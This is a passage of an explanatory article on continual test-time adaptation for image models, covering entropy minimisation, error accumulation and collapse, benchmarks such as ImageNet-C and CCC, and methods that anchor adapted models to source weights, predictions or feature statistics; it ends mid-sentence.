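# Keeping a model close to its source distribution during test-time adaptation

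## Adapting a deployed model without labels, and how it drifts

A machine-learning model usually stops learning once it is deployed. Test-time adaptation (TTA) continues to update the model, using the same unlabelled data on which it makes predictions in deployment. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) class TTA as a form of test-time learning, which changes the model itself, whereas other methods leave the model unchanged and use more computation for each answer.

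Consider a roadside camera whose classifier sorts passing objects into classes such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Its developers trained it on labelled daylight photographs (the source data), producing the source model. After deployment, the camera records images in fog, then at night, then in fog again. These unlabelled images, in order of arrival, form the target stream. Fog changes how a car looks but not its correct label, which is an example of covariate shift. Privacy or bandwidth limits often make the source data unavailable after deployment, and the model receives no signal when fog gives way to night. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) introduced this setting, in which a model adapts through a sequence of unannounced changes, as continual test-time adaptation (continual TTA).

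Test-time adaptation can improve accuracy substantially. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested an image classifier on photographs with artificial noise, blur and bad weather. At the highest of five severity levels, the source model got 56.5% of the images right, while the same model adapted with a method called Tent got 81.4%. Problems start when adaptation continues for a long time.

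### What adaptation changes inside the network

An image network passes its input through many layers, each with a number of channels. A channel is roughly a detector for one visual pattern, such as a vertical edge. The feature is the vector of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. The last layer, called the classifier head, is usually linear. It combines the entries of the feature into one score per class, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. TTA methods generally don't change the head. Fog therefore causes errors by moving the features while the head's decision regions stay where they were (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *The Batch Size Can Be One*). Adaptation has to move the features back to where the head classifies them correctly.

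Many methods do this through batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel. The layer subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, then multiplies the result by a trainable scale γ and adds a trainable shift β. During training, it computes μ and σ from the current batch of images and keeps running averages of both. In ordinary use after training, it applies those averages instead.

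Normalising with stored source statistics works while new images resemble the source images. Suppose a channel had mean 4 and standard deviation 2 on the source data, and the edge of a car produced the value 6, which normalises to 1. Fog lowers the contrast, so the channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the same edge produces 2.5. The stored statistics normalise this to −0.75, as if there were no edge. Statistics computed from the foggy batch normalise it to 1, as before.

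Replacing running statistics with batch statistics involves no learning, yet it produces most of the accuracy gain. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's test, it raised accuracy at the highest severity from 56.5% to 79.6%, and Tent's training added less than two points more. It can also lower accuracy. Each method they tried did worse than the source model on six or seven of 75 conditions, mostly mild ones such as light fog, where the source model was already at least 90% accurate. The batch also has to be varied, because the statistics of a batch containing almost nothing but cars reflect the cars as much as the fog. Networks that use group or layer normalisation avoid this problem by normalising within each image. They still have a trainable scale and shift, so the learning described next applies to them too.

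### Learning from the model's own predictions

With no labels, the training signal has to come from the predictions. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, chose entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. A prediction of 60% car, 30% cyclist and 10% pedestrian has an entropy of 0.90 (with natural logarithms). A prediction of 90%, 5% and 5% has 0.39, and a completely certain prediction has zero. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues supported this choice by observing that confident predictions on corrupted images are more often right, and that heavier corruption goes with higher entropy.

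One Tent step runs as follows. A batch arrives, the normalisation layers compute μ and σ from it, and the network outputs its predictions. Tent then averages the entropy of those predictions, works out how that average would change with each γ and β, and moves them a little way downhill:

γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ,  β ← β − η ∂H/∂β

The learning rate η sets the step size. Only the scales and shifts change, and they make up less than 1% of the model's weights. The update comes after the prediction, so it affects only the next batch.

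For a single prediction taken alone, a step that reduces the entropy H strengthens whichever class already has the highest probability, whether or not that class is correct. The slope of H with respect to the score of class c is −p(c)(log p(c) + H). For the 60/30/10 prediction, the slope is −0.23 for car, +0.09 for cyclist and +0.14 for pedestrian, so a gradient descent step raises the car score and lowers the other two.

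Pseudo-labelling relies on the same assumption more explicitly. It takes the class the model rates most probable and trains on it as though a person had supplied the label. Wang, Fink and colleagues observe that using the model's full prediction as its own training target amounts to entropy minimisation, so Tent is a soft version of pseudo-labelling.

A common refinement uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, both starting from the source weights. The teacher predicts classes for each batch, and the student trains to agree with it. After every step, the teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way, often a thousandth, towards the student's. This makes the teacher's weights an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's past weights, so it is called an EMA teacher. Its predictions are steadier than the student's. This method also uses no true labels, so the student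 learns the teacher's mistakes, and the averaging later passes some of them back to the teacher.

### How errors accumulate

All of this works if the guesses are mostly right and the wrong ones roughly cancel out. An invented example shows what can happen when the errors are mostly in the same direction.

In a toy example, a model gives one score to each of six images, three of cars and three of pedestrians. A positive score means car, a negative score means pedestrian, and a score further from zero means more confidence. In clear weather the cars score 3, 2 and 1 and the pedestrians −1, −2 and −3, so the model gets all six right. Fog adds 1.5 to every score. The cars now score 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 and the pedestrians 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so the source model mistakes one pedestrian for a car. Adaptation changes only a shift b that the model adds to every score, which stands in for Tent's β. Each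 update takes a gradient step of size 1 to reduce the summed entropy of the six predictions.

An image with score z and car probability p changes b by z·p·(1−p), which raises b if the model classifies the image as a car and lowers it if the model classifies it as a pedestrian. In clear weather these changes cancel and b stays at zero. In fog the three cars raise b by 0.32 in total. The effects of the two pedestrians with scores nearest zero cancel, and the remaining pedestrian lowers b by 0.22. So b rises by 0.10, although it should have fallen by 1.5.

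| Updates so far | Shift b | Next change in b | Images called "car" | Correct, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.10 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.38 | +0.20 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.59 | +0.27 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.20 | +0.45 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 1.66 | +0.56 | 6 | 3 |

The fourth update moves a second pedestrian's score above zero. That image now pushes the shift upwards too, and the steps keep growing. After seven updates the model classifies every image as a car. Its average entropy has fallen from 0.38 to 0.28, so adaptation appears to have gone well by the only measure available. When the fog clears, the shift of 1.66 still makes the model misclassify a pedestrian that the source model got right. The net push is still upwards, so further updates make it misclassify the other two pedestrians as well.

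This loop is error accumulation, and it ends in collapse. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition, that a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model left unadapted. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) uses a stricter one, that the model no longer predicts some classes that still occur in the stream. The toy model meets the first definition at the fourth update and the second at the seventh.

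The example is simplified, because normalising with batch statistics would remove a shift this uniform. But real fog shifts some images more than others, and the shift that remains after normalisation can start the same loop.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues knew that minimizing entropy on a single image has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the leading class. They relied on the batch to prevent this, since many different images share the same γ and β. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove that this protection fails once every image in the batch has the same leading class. If the leading class has probability p, the entropy H of that prediction is at least −log p, so p is at least exp(−H). It follows that the average probability of the leading class across the batch is at least exp(−L), where L is the mean entropy. When L falls to 0.1, that class holds at least 90%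 of the probability, and when L reaches zero, it holds all of it.

Kang and Guo study vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. Image corruption squeezes these models' image features together, which can make a single class the top prediction for every image. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which studies medical images, makes the related argument that the shift can merge clusters of different classes before adaptation begins, and entropy minimisation then tightens the wrong groups. In both accounts, the source model makes the first error and adaptation amplifies it.

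Hoang and colleagues analyse the loop in a model with two bell-shaped clusters, which keeps re-estimating the cluster centres from its own pseudo-labels. They inject the labelling errors by hand, so the analysis covers the effects of errors but not their causes. When one class disappears, the surviving cluster settles at the average of all the data. Whether this happens depends on how common each class is, how far apart the classes lie, how fast the model updates and what share of its pseudo-labels is wrong. An operator would most like to monitor the share of wrong pseudo-labels, but computing it requires true labels.

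### Benchmarks, and why their length matters

Most of the evidence comes from artificially corrupted photographs. CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C take the test images of three standard datasets, with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, and apply 15 corruptions (several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, JPEG compression and others) at five severities. Continual experiments typically run through all 15 in sequence at the highest severity. The CIFAR versions have 10,000 images per corruption. For ImageNet-C, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives 5,000 per corruption as the common protocol, while Press and colleagues use 50,000. Results on "continual ImageNet-C" can therefore come from streams that differ tenfold in length.

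Collapse may not appear on a short stream. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent through 256 batches of changing corruptions and saw none. Wang, Fink and colleagues did see it on CIFAR-100-C, where Tent's error rate rose from 37% on the first corruption to 90% on the fifteenth. The unadapted model's error rate on the fifteenth was 41%.

They also ran a test that resembles the roadside camera case, using driving scenes in fog, night, rain and snow, repeated ten times. The model had to assign a class to every pixel and was scored on the overlap between predicted and true regions. Tent's score fell from 69.0 in the first round to 61.8 in the tenth in fog, and from 40.2 to 29.8 at night. The source model scored 69.1 and 40.3 in every round, so Tent gave no improvement here even in the first round.

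Later benchmarks were longer. One repeats ImageNet-C, typically 20 times. Another, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), was built by Press and colleagues and runs for 7.5 million images. Each CCC image has two corruptions, and the severity of one rises in small steps while that of the other falls. Because some combinations are far harder than others, they first measured an unadapted network's accuracy on every combination, then chose sequences that kept its accuracy roughly constant, at about 34% on the easy version, 17% on the medium and 2% on the hard.

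Over a stream this long, Tent does worse than the unadapted model. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports that on medium CCC, with batches of 64 images, Tent averages 1.2% accuracy over the whole stream, against 16.8% without adaptation. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The stream amounts to about 117,000 updates, so a small bias in each can add up.

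Press and colleagues report that, on the same version of CCC, their unadapted model scores 17.3%, batch statistics without any training score 27.9%, and Tent scores 1.4%. Tent uses the same kind of batch statistics, so its lower score must come from its changes to γ and β, which carry over from batch to batch, whereas the statistics are recomputed for each batch. They also tested ETA, a relative of Tent that skips uncertain and redundant images. ETA scores only 1.1% on medium CCC, even though it appears to succeed on the 15 concatenated ImageNet-C corruptions, where it scores 43.8%.

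### The order of the stream

Benchmarks traditionally shuffle their images so that each batch holds a fair mix of classes, but a real camera may record only cars for ten minutes. In a class-correlated stream, examples of one class arrive close together. Experimenters create such a stream by grouping each class into a solid block or by drawing each batch's class proportions at random from a skewed distribution. The skew distorts the batch statistics and causes a long run of updates that favour one class.

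An experiment by Hwang and colleagues isolates the second effect. They fed ImageNet-C one image at a time to a network with group normalisation, which has no batch statistics to distort. EATA, which is ETA with an added penalty for moving away from the source weights, averaged 27.3% accuracy on a shuffled stream and 7.6% when the images were grouped by class. Repeating the data can also make adaptation fail. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, a teacher-student method designed for class-correlated streams, on CIFAR-10-C for twenty passes. It did well for the first few, but its error rate then rose above the source model's.

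Whether the model starts afresh when conditions change matters just as much. Many published results come from restoring the source weights at the start of each corruption, a protocol that Hwang and colleagues call episodic. In continual adaptation, the model carries its changes forward. In their shuffled single-image test, Tent's average accuracy is 24.1% with restarts and 1.3% without. Without restarts, its accuracy is already below 1% on the second corruption. The gap is smaller with ordinary batches on CIFAR-10-C, where Wang, Fink and colleagues measured an error rate of 18.6% with restarts and 20.7% without.

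Restarts of this kind require a signal each time the condition changes. The roadside camera has no such signal, though some methods reset the weights on a timer instead. Restarts also don't prevent collapse within a single condition. Hwang and colleagues ran single-image Tent on ImageNet-C's fog a hundred times, each time from fresh source weights, and accuracy fell below 5% in every run.

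## Three ways of staying close to the source: weights, predictions and features

Many methods try to prevent collapse by keeping the adapted model close to the source model in its weights, its predictions or the distribution of its features. For the roadside camera in fog, a model can be very close to the source by one of these measures and very far from it by another, and only the feature distance indicates how to adapt the model.

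### Comparing two models

Let θ₀ be the source weights and θ the adapted weights. The weight distance is ‖θ − θ₀‖², the sum of the squared differences between them. The sum usually covers only the weights that the method updates, which for Tent are the scales and shifts. Computing it requires a saved copy of θ₀ but no images.

A weight anchor puts a price on this distance. *DESA-TTA* (2026) takes the weights θ̃ that an ordinary update has produced and replaces them with the θ that minimises

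½‖θ − θ̃‖² + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

where λ sets the strength of the anchor. The solution is θ = (1 − α)θ̃ + αθ₀, with α = λ/(1 + λ). Penalising the distance in this way is therefore the same as blending in a little of the source weights. With λ = 1 the blend halves the distance, and with λ = 0.1 it removes about 9% of it. It shrinks helpful and harmful changes by the same fraction.

Weight distance is easy to compute but is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Many networks contain units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving those that lead out of it moves the weights a long way but leaves the network's outputs the same. A much smaller change elsewhere might alter many predictions.

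Prediction distance compares the outputs of the two models on the same input, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(c) log(p₀(c) / p(c))

Here p₀(c) is the source model's probability for class c, p(c) is the adapted model's, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the source model gives 60% car, 30% cyclist and 10% pedestrian, and the adapted model gives 90%, 5% and 5%. The divergence is 0.36. Swapping the two models gives 0.24, because the formula weights each class by its probability under whichever model comes first. He, Guo and Jin (2026), in *Decoupling Stability and Plasticity for Multi-Modal Test-Time Adaptation*, put the adapted model first. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which doesn't depend on the order because it averages the KL divergences of both predictions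 from their midpoint.

Computing this distance requires running the source model alongside the adapted one. Penalising it on foggy images also encourages the adapted model to repeat the source model's mistakes on those images. On the hard version of CCC, the source model in *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* gets only about 1% of images right, so nearly all the predictions the penalty preserves are wrong.

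### Comparing two sets of features

Feature distance compares the source model's features for source images with the current model's features for target images, so both the model and the images differ. Developers can run the source images through the model before deployment and store only a summary of the features, without keeping the images.

Overall matching uses one summary for all classes together. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *CAFA*, write a simple version as

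‖μₛ − μₜ‖² + ‖Σₛ − Σₜ‖²

where μₛ and μₜ are the mean source and target features. The covariance matrices Σₛ and Σₜ record how much each entry of the feature varies and which entries vary together, and the second term adds up the squared differences between their entries. *Covariance-aware Feature Alignment with Pre-computed Source Statistics for Test-time Adaptation* (2022) instead treats both sets of features as bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and averages the KL divergence between them in both directions.

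Class-by-class matching stores a mean μ_c and a covariance Σ_c for each class c. A batch of 64 images spread over 1,000 classes is far too small to estimate these for the target data, so Jung and colleagues compare each feature z with the source cluster of its predicted class ŷ:

(z − μ_ŷ)ᵀ Σ_ŷ⁻¹ (z − μ_ŷ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to departures in directions where the class's source features vary widely. Without the covariance, it becomes the squared Euclidean distance to the class mean, or source prototype. *Mitigating the Bias in the Model for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Chung, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses this simpler version.

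The toy model from the previous section shows why classes matter. Its score is a feature with a single entry. In clear weather, the three cars average 2, the three pedestrians average −2, and all six images average 0. Fog adds 1.5 to every score, which raises the overall mean to 1.5. Overall matching therefore shifts every score by −1.5, which exactly cancels the effect of the fog. But if only the three cars pass the camera, their foggy scores average 3.5, so overall matching shifts them by −3.5 and leaves them at 1, 0 and −1. One car now counts as a pedestrian and another is undecided. Class-by-class matching compares 3.5 with the car mean of 2, so it still applies the correct shift of −1.5.

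However, class-by-class matching relies on the predicted classes. If the adapted model swapped the features of cars and pedestrians, both distances would be zero. The overall mean and spread would be unchanged, and each car, now classified as a pedestrian, would lie among the source pedestrians.

Jung and colleagues tested both kinds of matching on two corruption benchmarks and on Office-Home, which moves a model between art, clip art, product images and ordinary photographs. These are their error rates, in percent:

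| Benchmark | Unadapted | Batch statistics only | Overall matching | Class-by-class matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 29.1 | 15.6 | 19.1 | 13.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.0 | 68.5 | 72.4 | 59.1 |
| Office-Home | 53.8 | 52.7 | 55.4 | 49.5 |

Overall matching did worse than simply replacing the normalisation statistics, and on Office-Home it did worse than no adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, it drew features towards other classes as well as their own.

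Part of the gap comes from the distance formula, though. When they used KL divergence on CIFAR-10-C, overall matching had an error rate of 13.2% and class-by-class matching 12.5%. So overall matching does poorly in the table more because it compares means and covariances by squared differences than because it ignores the classes. They give no KL result for ImageNet-C, where the batches are too small.

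The two kinds of matching can also work together. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2022) filters out unreliable images before it matches class clusters, then adds overall matching so that the rejected images still contribute to the adaptation.

### Why closing the feature gap moves the model

Suppose the camera's model stays frozen as the fog comes in. Its weight distance is zero, and so is its prediction distance, because the same model gives the same output for the same image. But its feature distance is large, because fog shifts the features. The ImageNet model that Chung and colleagues used classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly but 24.4% of foggy ones, even though its weights are unchanged.

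Reducing that feature distance requires changing the network. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) uses a second network to estimate the direction in which source features become denser from any point in feature space. The method then updates the normalisation layers to move the features of corrupted images in that direction. *SPeaR* (2026) freezes every source weight and trains small added modules to steer the features. The original weights stay at zero distance from the source, but the modules change the network, so a fair measure of distance has to include them. A separate penalty limits how far the modules steer the features.

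Features can also move while predictions stay the same. If a linear head turns a feature with 2,048 entries into 10 class scores, the feature can move in at least 2,038 independent directions without changing any score. *Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature penalty to its prediction penalty because matching predictions does not limit such movement.

A feature alignment loss therefore both adapts the model and restrains it. It pulls the features of foggy images towards the source features, and it resists self-training that would move them away. Chung and colleagues give both purposes for their prototype loss. *Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment* (2022) also aligns features to adapt the model and relies on the stored source statistics to prevent catastrophic failure. A weight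 anchor only restrains the model, because its penalty is lowest at the source weights whatever the images look like.

An example with one parameter shows how the two interact. The feature is a single number, with mean 0 on source images and mean 2 on target images, and the model can add a shift b to it. The remaining mismatch is 2 + b. Adding a weight anchor of strength λ to the squared mismatch gives the loss

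(2 + b)² + λb²

Its slope, 2(2 + b) + 2λb, is zero at b = −2/(1 + λ). The mismatch left over is 2λ/(1 + λ).

| Anchor strength λ | Best shift b | Mismatch left | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | −1.82 | 0.18 | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | −0.18 | 1.82 | 9% |

Niu and colleagues write the general form of this loss as a divergence between target and source features plus λ times a penalty for moving away from the frozen source model. In the example, any such penalty, however small, leaves some of the fog's effect uncorrected.

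The anchor does help when the fog clears. The model still applies the shift it learned in fog, so the source features, which used to average 0, now average b. With λ = 0 they average −2, an error as large as the one the fog caused, while with λ = 1 they are off by only 1. In either case, the feature loss then starts to pull b back towards 0, since the incoming images now resemble the source images.

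### Drift and forgetting

Drift is distance from the source model, by any of these measures. Forgetting is a loss of accuracy on source data, which He and colleagues compute as source accuracy before adaptation minus source accuracy afterwards. Maharana and colleagues distinguish this loss of general competence, which developers had checked before deployment, from forgetting in ordinary continual learning, where a model gets worse at earlier training tasks. *AcTTA* (2026) argues that researchers should routinely measure forgetting alongside accuracy on the target stream, because target accuracy alone can hide the loss.

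Chung and colleagues measured how well models classify clean images after adaptation by adding the clean test images after the 15 corruptions. On ImageNet, EATA, which uses a weight penalty, classified 73.8% of them correctly and Tent 49.9%, compared with 76.1% for the unadapted model. The models kept adapting on the clean images and could have recovered some accuracy, so their accuracy just after the last corruption may have been lower. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) checked accuracy on the original domain after each adaptation step and found that it kept falling for Tent and two later methods, CoTTA and ROID.

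A model can drift without forgetting much. In the CIFAR-100-C experiments of Chung and colleagues, a teacher-student method called RMT raised accuracy on fog from 49.7% to 69.7%, so it must have changed the predicted class of at least a fifth of the foggy images. Its accuracy on clean images was 78.3%, against 78.9% for the source model. RMT lost more accuracy on clean ImageNet images, where it scored 66.6%, almost ten points below the source model. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) also reports little forgetting in walking robots. Two methods adapted the robots through increasingly severe disturbances, and both recovered their original performance as soon as the robots returned to undisturbed flat ground.

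A model can't forget without some kind of drift, since its accuracy can't change unless its outputs do. But it can forget while one particular measure of drift stays at zero. T3A, for example, freezes the feature extractor and rebuilds only the classifier, using features from the target stream. The extractor's weights and the features it computes for any given image stay the same, yet the adapted model's accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 33.7%, less than half the source model's.

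Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence from the original model predicted forgetting better than changes in weights or internal features did. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change and 52% to 55% for changes in internal features. Models whose weights changed little sometimes forgot more than models whose weights changed a lot. For large language models, the KL curve explained 71% of the variation.

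Later papers found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss of performance on other tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with just six data points per comparison. All of this work concerns fine-tuning on new tasks. In test-time adaptation, the KL divergence on target images is attractive because an operator can compute it without source data. But it can't directly measure forgetting, because useful adaptation also raises it, as RMT's corrected predictions in fog must have done.

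### Replaying source examples

Replay addresses forgetting directly by continuing to train the model on stored source examples while it adapts. It is widely used in ordinary continual learning, but Maharana and colleagues note that continual TTA normally rules it out because the source data is unavailable after deployment. Stored feature statistics can't replace those examples. They provide a target for the features of foggy images, but a class mean can't be run through the whole network to check how the current model would treat a daylight photograph.

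Replay also restrains the model differently from a weight anchor, although the two coincide in the one-parameter example. There, replayed source features would average b instead of 0, so a penalty on the squared error would grow as b², as the anchor's does. If the model could apply its shift only to foggy images, daylight features would not move, and the replay penalty would be zero however large b became. The anchor's penalty would still be λb².

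He and colleagues use this kind of separation in a classifier for video with sound. They add a module for absorbing shifts to each of the two inputs, and the model bypasses that module whenever the input looks normal. The module can then change a lot without overwriting the model's behavior on source data.

Jang and colleagues use a form of replay that doesn't require keeping the original images. Before deployment, they compress the source dataset into a small set of synthetic images and record the source model's predictions on them. During adaptation, they penalise the KL divergence between the current model's predictions on these images and the recorded ones. They also align target features with the synthetic images' features, and blend the current weights with the source weights when updates look harmful.

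## Matching the source's feature statistics

A feature alignment loss needs a record of the source features that developers can ship with the model. Most methods store simple statistics, such as the mean and variance of each channel, the covariances between channels, or a histogram of each channel's values. After deployment, the method computes the same statistics on target images and adjusts the network until the two sets match. The method uses no class labels, so it doesn't rely on the model's predictions, but it also can't distinguish a change in the weather from a change in the mix of classes.

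### Batch statistics as implicit matching

The simplest kind of matching requires no extra record or training. The batch normalisation layers use the foggy batch's own statistics, as the first section described, so before γ and β are applied, each channel again has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as it did on source images. According to *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), batch statistics work because they move the features towards the distribution that the source model handles well.

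The replacement can also be partial. Touko, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition*, worked with muscle signals from electrodes on the forearm, which a small network sorts into seven types of grasp. The signals change from day to day as electrodes move and muscles tire. They normalised each channel with a blended mean,

μ = (1 − α) μ_source + α μ_target

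and blended the variances in the same way. When the network had seen only two or four gestures, a large α could make it less accurate, because so few gestures represent the full set poorly. With 7 or 14 gestures, larger values of α helped, and accuracy recovered to about 69%. They therefore also tested a version in which α grows with the amount of data seen.

Batch statistics describe each channel separately, so they miss some shifts. Suppose two channels each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and their values are always equal on source images but always opposite in fog. Each channel still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so replacing the source statistics with those of the foggy images changes nothing. Vision transformers usually have no batch normalisation, so they have no batch statistics to replace.

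### Turning stored statistics into a loss

An explicit loss can handle both cases, but developers have to choose which layers to match and how much to store. For the 2,048-entry feature of ResNet-50, a common image network, the means and variances take 4,096 numbers. Means with a full covariance matrix take about 2.1 million. Ten-bin histograms of every entry take 20,480, but they leave out the relations between entries. A joint histogram would include them but need 10 to the power of 2,048 cells.

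Consider one channel whose output is γx + β, with source values γ = 2 and β = 1. On source images x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the stored output mean is 1 and the stored standard deviation is 2. In fog x has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, which gives an output mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1. Squaring the two gaps gives the loss

(0.2γ + β − 1)² + (0.5γ − 2)²

which starts at 1.16. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves γ to 2.08 and β to 0.92, and the loss falls to 1.03. Further steps lead towards γ = 4 and β = 0.2, where both gaps are zero.

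This loss doesn't use the model's predictions, and its target is fixed, so wrong predictions can't reinforce themselves as they did in the first section's toy example. The model can still adapt poorly if the stored statistics are a bad target for the incoming images.

### Covariances and histograms

Liu, Kothari and colleagues, in *TTT++* (2021), introduced matching as a safeguard for test-time training, in which a network learns its main task together with a side task that needs no labels, then continues training on the side task alone after deployment. They showed that under a large shift, this continued training can damage the features the main task relies on. To counter this, they added the squared gaps in mean and covariance between source and test features to the loss, using the previous section's formula for overall matching. They applied it to the encoder's output and to the smaller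 output of the side task's head.

Estimating a covariance matrix takes many images, so one method keeps a queue of features from recent batches. On the fog images in CIFAR-100-C, matching with batches of 64 images gave an error rate of 40.3%. A queue of 16 such batches lowered it to 36.0%, slightly better than the 37.0% from single batches of 256. Some features in the queue come from slightly older versions of the model, but the benefit of the larger sample outweighed this.

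Matching covariances reduced error more than matching means. Averaged over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the error rate was 15.7% with batch statistics alone, 14.5% when matching only the means, 12.0% when matching only the covariances, and 11.9% when matching both.

These results are much better than those of Jung and colleagues, whose squared-difference version of overall matching had an error rate of 19.1% on the same benchmark and did worse than batch statistics. The second matching point explains little of the difference, since Liu and colleagues still reached 13.0% error when they matched only the encoder's output. How well matching works therefore depends on more than the formula. The source model's training, the batch size and the choice of weights to update could all contribute.

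Matching did not help with the natural shift in CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set of ordinary photographs on which models do somewhat worse than on the original test images. The unadapted model had an error rate of 12.1%, and matching alone left it unchanged, while training on the side task reduced it to 9.7%. Artificial corruptions change all images in a similar way, which a shift in overall statistics captures well, but the differences between two collections of photographs are less uniform.

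*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) replaced means and covariances with histograms. Its method, BUFR, divides the range of each feature entry into bins and stores the share of source images in each. The bins have soft edges, so the shares change smoothly with the features and gradient descent can work. The loss sums the symmetric KL divergence between source and target histograms over all feature entries and class scores. Histograms can record lopsided or two-peaked distributions, which Eastwood and colleagues found to be common.

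BUFR also changes the order of training. It adapts the earliest block of layers first and then releases later blocks one at a time. If the first layers can learn to extract the same edges from blurred images as from sharp ones, the later layers hardly need to change. Eastwood and colleagues tested this on handwritten characters under a range of shifts, with these accuracies in percent:

| Method | All shifts | Most severe shift |
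|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.5 | 3.8 |
| Batch statistics | 46.2 | 3.7 |
| Matching each entry's mean and variance | 51.8 | 4.8 |
| Matching means and full covariance | 67.9 | 29.8 |
| Matching histograms, all layers at once | 74.4 | 15.3 |
| Matching histograms, early layers first (BUFR) | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Training on labelled target data | 86.8 | 85.7 |

On the most severe shift, almost all of BUFR's success comes from the order in which it trains the layers. Matching histograms while training all layers at once did worse there than matching covariances. A loss on overall statistics has many solutions, most of which scramble what the later layers have learned. Training the early layers first seems to steer the network away from those solutions.

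When the shift is artificial, it is also possible to check whether the method restores the original features. The BUFR paper measures the average distance between the source model's features for a clean character and the adapted model's features for the shifted version of the same character. The distance was 3.2 without adaptation, 2.6 with pseudo-labelling and 1.2 with BUFR. This is stronger evidence than agreement between histograms, because it compares the features image by image.

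These results are better than one could expect from a camera in use, because BUFR trained for several epochs on a fixed target set and Eastwood and colleagues chose their settings with labelled target data. They also ran a single-pass version, which beat earlier methods on CIFAR-10-C and was competitive on CIFAR-100-C. They acknowledge that matching each entry separately may not restore the joint distribution, for the reason shown in the two-channel example.

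Because these losses don't depend on classes, they also work for tasks other than classification. *ActMAD* (Mirza, Jané Soneira and colleagues, 2022) matched the statistics of internal activations in an object detector, which has to find and outline objects as well as name them. The detector was trained on clear driving scenes, and on foggy versions of such scenes the method scored 15.4% better than previous approaches.

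### Prompts and corrections learned in advance

Wang and Wang (2026), in *FOZO*, match statistics in a vision transformer without changing its weights. A transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which the classifier head uses to make the prediction. FOZO inserts three further vectors, called prompts, and trains only those. Before deployment it records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the class token, once across the shallow half of the layers and once across the deep half. Its loss is the entropy of the predictions plus 0.4 times

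‖μ_target − μ_source‖ + ‖σ_target − σ_source‖

summed over the two halves.

Training normally sends error signals backwards through the network, which takes a lot of memory. FOZO estimates the slope of the loss from forward passes alone. It measures the loss once with a small random change added to the prompts and once with the same change subtracted. It then moves the prompts in the direction that gave the lower loss, by an amount proportional to the difference. This uses 831 MiB of memory, compared with 5,495 MiB for Tent, and it works on compressed models that don't support backward passes well.

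On a continual run through ImageNet-C, the unadapted model reached 55.1% accuracy, and FOZO with entropy alone reached 57.3%. Adding the matching loss raised that to 60.1%, and varying the size of the random changes raised it to 62.7%. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy a little, because Wang and Wang estimated the source statistics on ImageNet's validation images, and ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of those images. A mean over thousands of images reveals little about any one of them, but someone deploying the model wouldn't have clean versions of the images it will receive.

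Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, move most of the matching to before deployment. Their method, Drift-TTA, follows the average feature vector h from layer to layer, a sequence they call the hidden trajectory. They corrupt clean images themselves, then train small added modules so that each corrupted image produces nearly the same trajectory as its clean original:

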